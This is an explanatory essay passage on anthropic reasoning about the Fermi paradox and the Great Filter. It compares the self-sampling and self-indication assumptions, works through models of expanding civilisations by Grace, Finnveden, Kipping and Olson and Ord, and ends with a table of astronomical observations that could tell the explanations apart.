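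This removes the main reason for inferring from the silence that civilisations face a high hazard. The hazard could still be high, because the silence barely changes our estimate of how long civilisations are likely to last. Someone with independent evidence that civilisations usually destroy themselves can still believe it, but the silence alone is no longer a good reason to.

### Two rules for counting observers

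Sandberg, Drexler and Ord draw no conclusion from our existence. Whether we should draw one depends on the choice between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), which came up earlier in the dispute over survivors' records.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, one person wakes up in room 1. If it lands heads, two people wake up, one in room 1 and one in room 2. You wake up knowing all this, but not your room number.

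Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who actually exist. You would exist either way, so heads and tails remain equally likely. If you then learn that you are in room 1, tails becomes more likely, because everyone is in room 1 if the coin lands tails, but only half the people are there if it lands heads.

Under SIA, you start by giving heads twice the weight of tails, because heads creates twice as many people you could be. Learning that you are in room 1 then makes heads and tails equally likely.

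| | Chance of tails | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, room unknown | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, room 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| SIA, room unknown | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| SIA, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result for SSA in room 1 is a small version of the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If 10²⁰ people will eventually live, only one in a billion of them is born this early, so under SSA our early position is evidence that humanity will end sooner. SIA cancels this effect because it gives more weight to futures with more people.

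### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

SIA leads to a different kind of doomsday. In *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, Katja Grace (2010) imagines three planets and three stages of development, where our stage is the middle one. She considers three cases. Exactly one planet reaches the last stage in each, but the obstacle that stops the other two comes at a different point.

| Where the other two planets stop | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 |
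|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the three cases start out equally likely, SIA weights them by their total populations, 3 to 5 to 7. Knowing that we are at stage 2 changes the weights to 1 to 1 to 3, so the probability that the obstacle lies ahead of us is 60%. With ten billion planets instead of three, the weights would be 1 to 1 to ten billion, and the obstacle would almost certainly lie ahead.

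SIA favours galaxies with many civilisations at our stage, and the silence limits how many of them can go on to expand. Suppose that a galaxy where only one civilisation ever reaches our stage and a galaxy where 50 million do are equally likely at first. SIA then favours the crowded galaxy by 50 million to one. The silence is evidence against the crowded galaxy, but it outweighs SIA only if more than about one civilisation in 2.8 million expands far enough to reach us. If fewer do, the galaxy where intelligent life begins often is still more likely.

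This supports only the version of the high-hazard argument in which civilisations are destroyed after reaching our stage. Asteroids, supernovae and other catastrophes that prevent intelligence from evolving reduce the number of observers at our stage, just as a rare origin of life does, so SIA counts against both.

SIA also doesn't favour destruction over other obstacles that come just as late. If interstellar travel is impossible, or if every civilisation stays at home or hides, there can be just as many observers like us. But SIA still makes our own survival less likely. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) show that SIA raises the probability of failure for every independent challenge that all civilisations must pass before they expand. Suppose surviving is one challenge and wanting to expand is another, and we thought success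 rates of 90% and 10% equally likely for each. Under SIA, we should be 90% sure of the lower rate for each challenge.

Hanson accepted that SIA implies doom if there is a Great Filter, and wrote about it in a post called *Very Bad News*.

SSA can point the same way. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace found that SIA and a related principle reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of SSA varies. Her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, explains that SSA's effect depends on the reference class, the group from which we imagine ourselves randomly picked. The usual doomsday argument applies if the class includes our distant descendants, but if it includes only people at our stage, SSA gives no such reason to expect a late filter.

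### How expansion changes the result

Where expanding civilisations are common, they leave fewer planets for new observers, so there may be fewer observers like us even though civilisations arise more often.

In his paper on filling the universe, Kipping works out where the balance lies. Let λ now be the launch rate per galaxy, so that expansions have filled a share 1 − exp(−kλ) of the universe, where k is a constant. Suppose that observers like us arise at a rate proportional to λ, but only in places that nobody has filled. Their number is then proportional to

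λ × exp(−kλ)

The first factor grows as civilisations become more common, and the second shrinks as they fill the available space. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1 − kλ, so the curve peaks when kλ = 1. At that point, civilisations fill 1 − exp(−1), or about 63%, of the universe.

If we give equal prior weight to each order of magnitude of λ, the filled share of the universe is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. There is then a 90% chance that between 5% and 95% of the universe is full, and only a one-in-a-million chance that less than a millionth of it is.

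A more detailed calculation gives almost the same answer. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, estimated that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets were close enough and old enough for civilisations travelling from them at 80% of the speed of light to have reached us by now. After combining SIA with the silence, he found a median chance of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ that such a planet produces an expanding civilisation. Multiplying the two gives 0.68 expected arrivals, so the chance that nobody has arrived is about one half.

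This differs greatly from Grace's conclusion. Our neighbourhood can look quiet even if civilisations survive and travel between galaxies, because we can exist only where they haven't arrived. Intelligent life would be common in the universe but could still be very rare in any one galaxy. Finnveden gets this result partly by assuming that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands. If expansion is impossible or almost always fails, SIA instead favours a universe full of civilisations that never expand.

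Olson and Ord leave both possibilities open. In their model, γ is the rate at which civilisations like ours arise, q is the share of them that expand, and v is the speed of expansion. The number of observers like us is proportional to γ × exp(−γqv³s), where s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. They spread their prior for γ evenly over many orders of magnitude. Adding up the possibilities then gives a total weight proportional to

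1 / (q × v³)

SIA therefore favours universes where few civilisations expand, and those that do expand slowly. If we initially thought speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely, we should become 99.9% sure of the lower speed.

Astronomers could reverse the effect on our estimate of the expansion speed, v. At low speeds, SIA favours a high rate of emergence, and slow expanders are visible long before they arrive. A perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations would therefore exactly restore our original estimate of v. It would not change our estimate of q, because the rate γ is uncertain enough that a lower value could account for the result. Only expanding ourselves would reverse that estimate, and by then the new estimate would come too late to guide us.

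Olson and Ord treat the low speed estimate as a test of SIA. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star, aims for 20% of light speed. If SIA is right, the project's engineers should meet frustrating difficulties. If speeds far above 20% of light speed turn out to be practical, we should doubt the low estimate, and therefore also the prediction of higher extinction risk.

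Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* combines hard steps, the lifetimes of stars and expanding civilisations in one model, and its results depend heavily on which of the two rules is used. Under SIA, the part of the universe that we could ever reach will almost certainly contain many expanding civilisations. Under SSA, there is about an 85% chance that it will contain none. That figure assumes uncertainty about whether planets around red dwarfs and other long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, other expanding civilisations become likely under SSA too, because humanity would otherwise have arrived oddly early.

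### Should more observers make a hypothesis more likely?

The main objection to SIA is that it lets us settle factual questions with hardly any evidence. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* gives the example of two galaxies that each begin with one living planet. In the first, life spreads between the stars until ten billion planets have it, and in the second it never spreads. If both galaxies exist, hardly anyone would dispute that an observer is ten billion times as likely to be in the first. SIA gives the same odds when only one of them exists and we don't know which, so we could conclude that life spreads between stars without looking at any.

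One reader of Grace's summary took this further, arguing that if more observers are always better, every planetary system should have had a long sequence of civilisations.

Defenders of SIA can reply that evidence limits its influence. We have seen no trace of earlier civilisations on the Moon, and a strong physical argument against life spreading between stars could still outweigh odds of ten billion to one. But where evidence is scarce, as it is for the number of civilisations in other galaxies, the answer depends largely on SIA.

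Philosophers disagree about whether there is any good argument for the self-indication assumption (SIA). Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* examines several and finds them flawed or inconclusive. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Accepting SIA is uncomfortable too, because it avoids the original doomsday argument but leads to Grace's.

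Finnveden prefers a third approach, called anthropic decision theory, in which our existence doesn't change the probabilities. But if many civilisations like ours exist, they will tend to make the same choices we do, so our choices matter more. Someone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe should therefore act as if SIA were correct, without believing that civilisations are common.

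The silence therefore supports late destruction only if we accept a disputed rule and if expansion nearly always fails. Without that rule, the silence mostly suggests that intelligent life rarely begins.

### Why finding life could be bad news

Like Hanson, Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news for humanity, and he hoped the search would find nothing. The more complex the life, the worse the news, because more of the steps we have already passed would look easy and the hard step would more likely be ahead of us.

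Suppose we give the filter a 60% chance of lying at the origin of life, a 30% chance of lying in later evolution, and a 10% chance of lying ahead of us. Finding that life began independently on Mars would practically rule out the first possibility. The other two would keep their ratio of three to one, so the chance that the filter is ahead of us would rise from 10% to 25%. If we also found fossils of complex animals there, we could rule out most of the possibility that the filter lies in later evolution.

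Finding life elsewhere would tell us much about how easily life begins only if that life arose independently of ours. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and microbes might have travelled with them, so Martian life with the same genetic code as ours could share our origin.

Finding a second origin of life would lower our estimated chance of surviving and expanding, by an amount that depends on how uncertain later evolution is. If only the origin of life could be extremely improbable, the effect would be like that in the simplified example, where the median chance fell to one in 3.4 million. If the steps to complex cells or intelligence could be just as improbable, they could still explain the silence, and our prospects would change much less.

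Bostrom's reasoning matters most to people who don't use SIA. Someone who accepts Grace's argument already expects life to be common and the filter to be ahead, so a fossil on Mars would hardly change their mind.

### Observations that could tell the explanations apart

More silence from radio searches would do little to distinguish rare emergence from short lifetimes, because both would produce it. The table lists observations that would be more useful.

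| Observation | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independent origin of life, on Earth or elsewhere | life begins readily | life rarely begins |
| No sign of life on hundreds of old, wet, rocky planets | life rarely begins, or young biospheres soon die | life begins readily and catastrophes strike later |
| Many planets with microbes, few with oxygen-rich air | a hard step or a slow change comes before oxygen | intelligence arises readily |
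| Many planets with oxygen-rich air, none with technology | later steps are hard, or civilisations are short-lived | life or photosynthesis is the main obstacle |
| Traces on the Moon of radiation from the times of several mass extinctions | cosmic catastrophes hold back complex life | such catastrophes are as rare as current estimates suggest |
| Several civilisations, all about as old as ours | galaxy-wide catastrophes recently became rare | intelligence almost never evolves |
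| Ruins of several extinct civilisations | civilisations often begin and rarely last | intelligence almost never evolves |
| A living civilisation millions of years old nearby | civilisations can last without expanding, or hide | nearly all civilisations destroy themselves |
| Large, distant regions of altered galaxies | expanding civilisations exist but haven't reached us | every civilisation fails before it expands |

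Ruins would be the most direct evidence that intelligent life often begins and is usually destroyed. About one in 2,500 of the Galaxy's sites lies within 1,000 light years of us. The busy galaxy described earlier would contain about 20,000 dead civilisations within that distance, while the sparse one would have about a 2% chance of containing even one. A single ruin that close would favour the busy galaxy by about 50 to one. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how long the remains of a civilisation last or whether we could recognise them from so far away.
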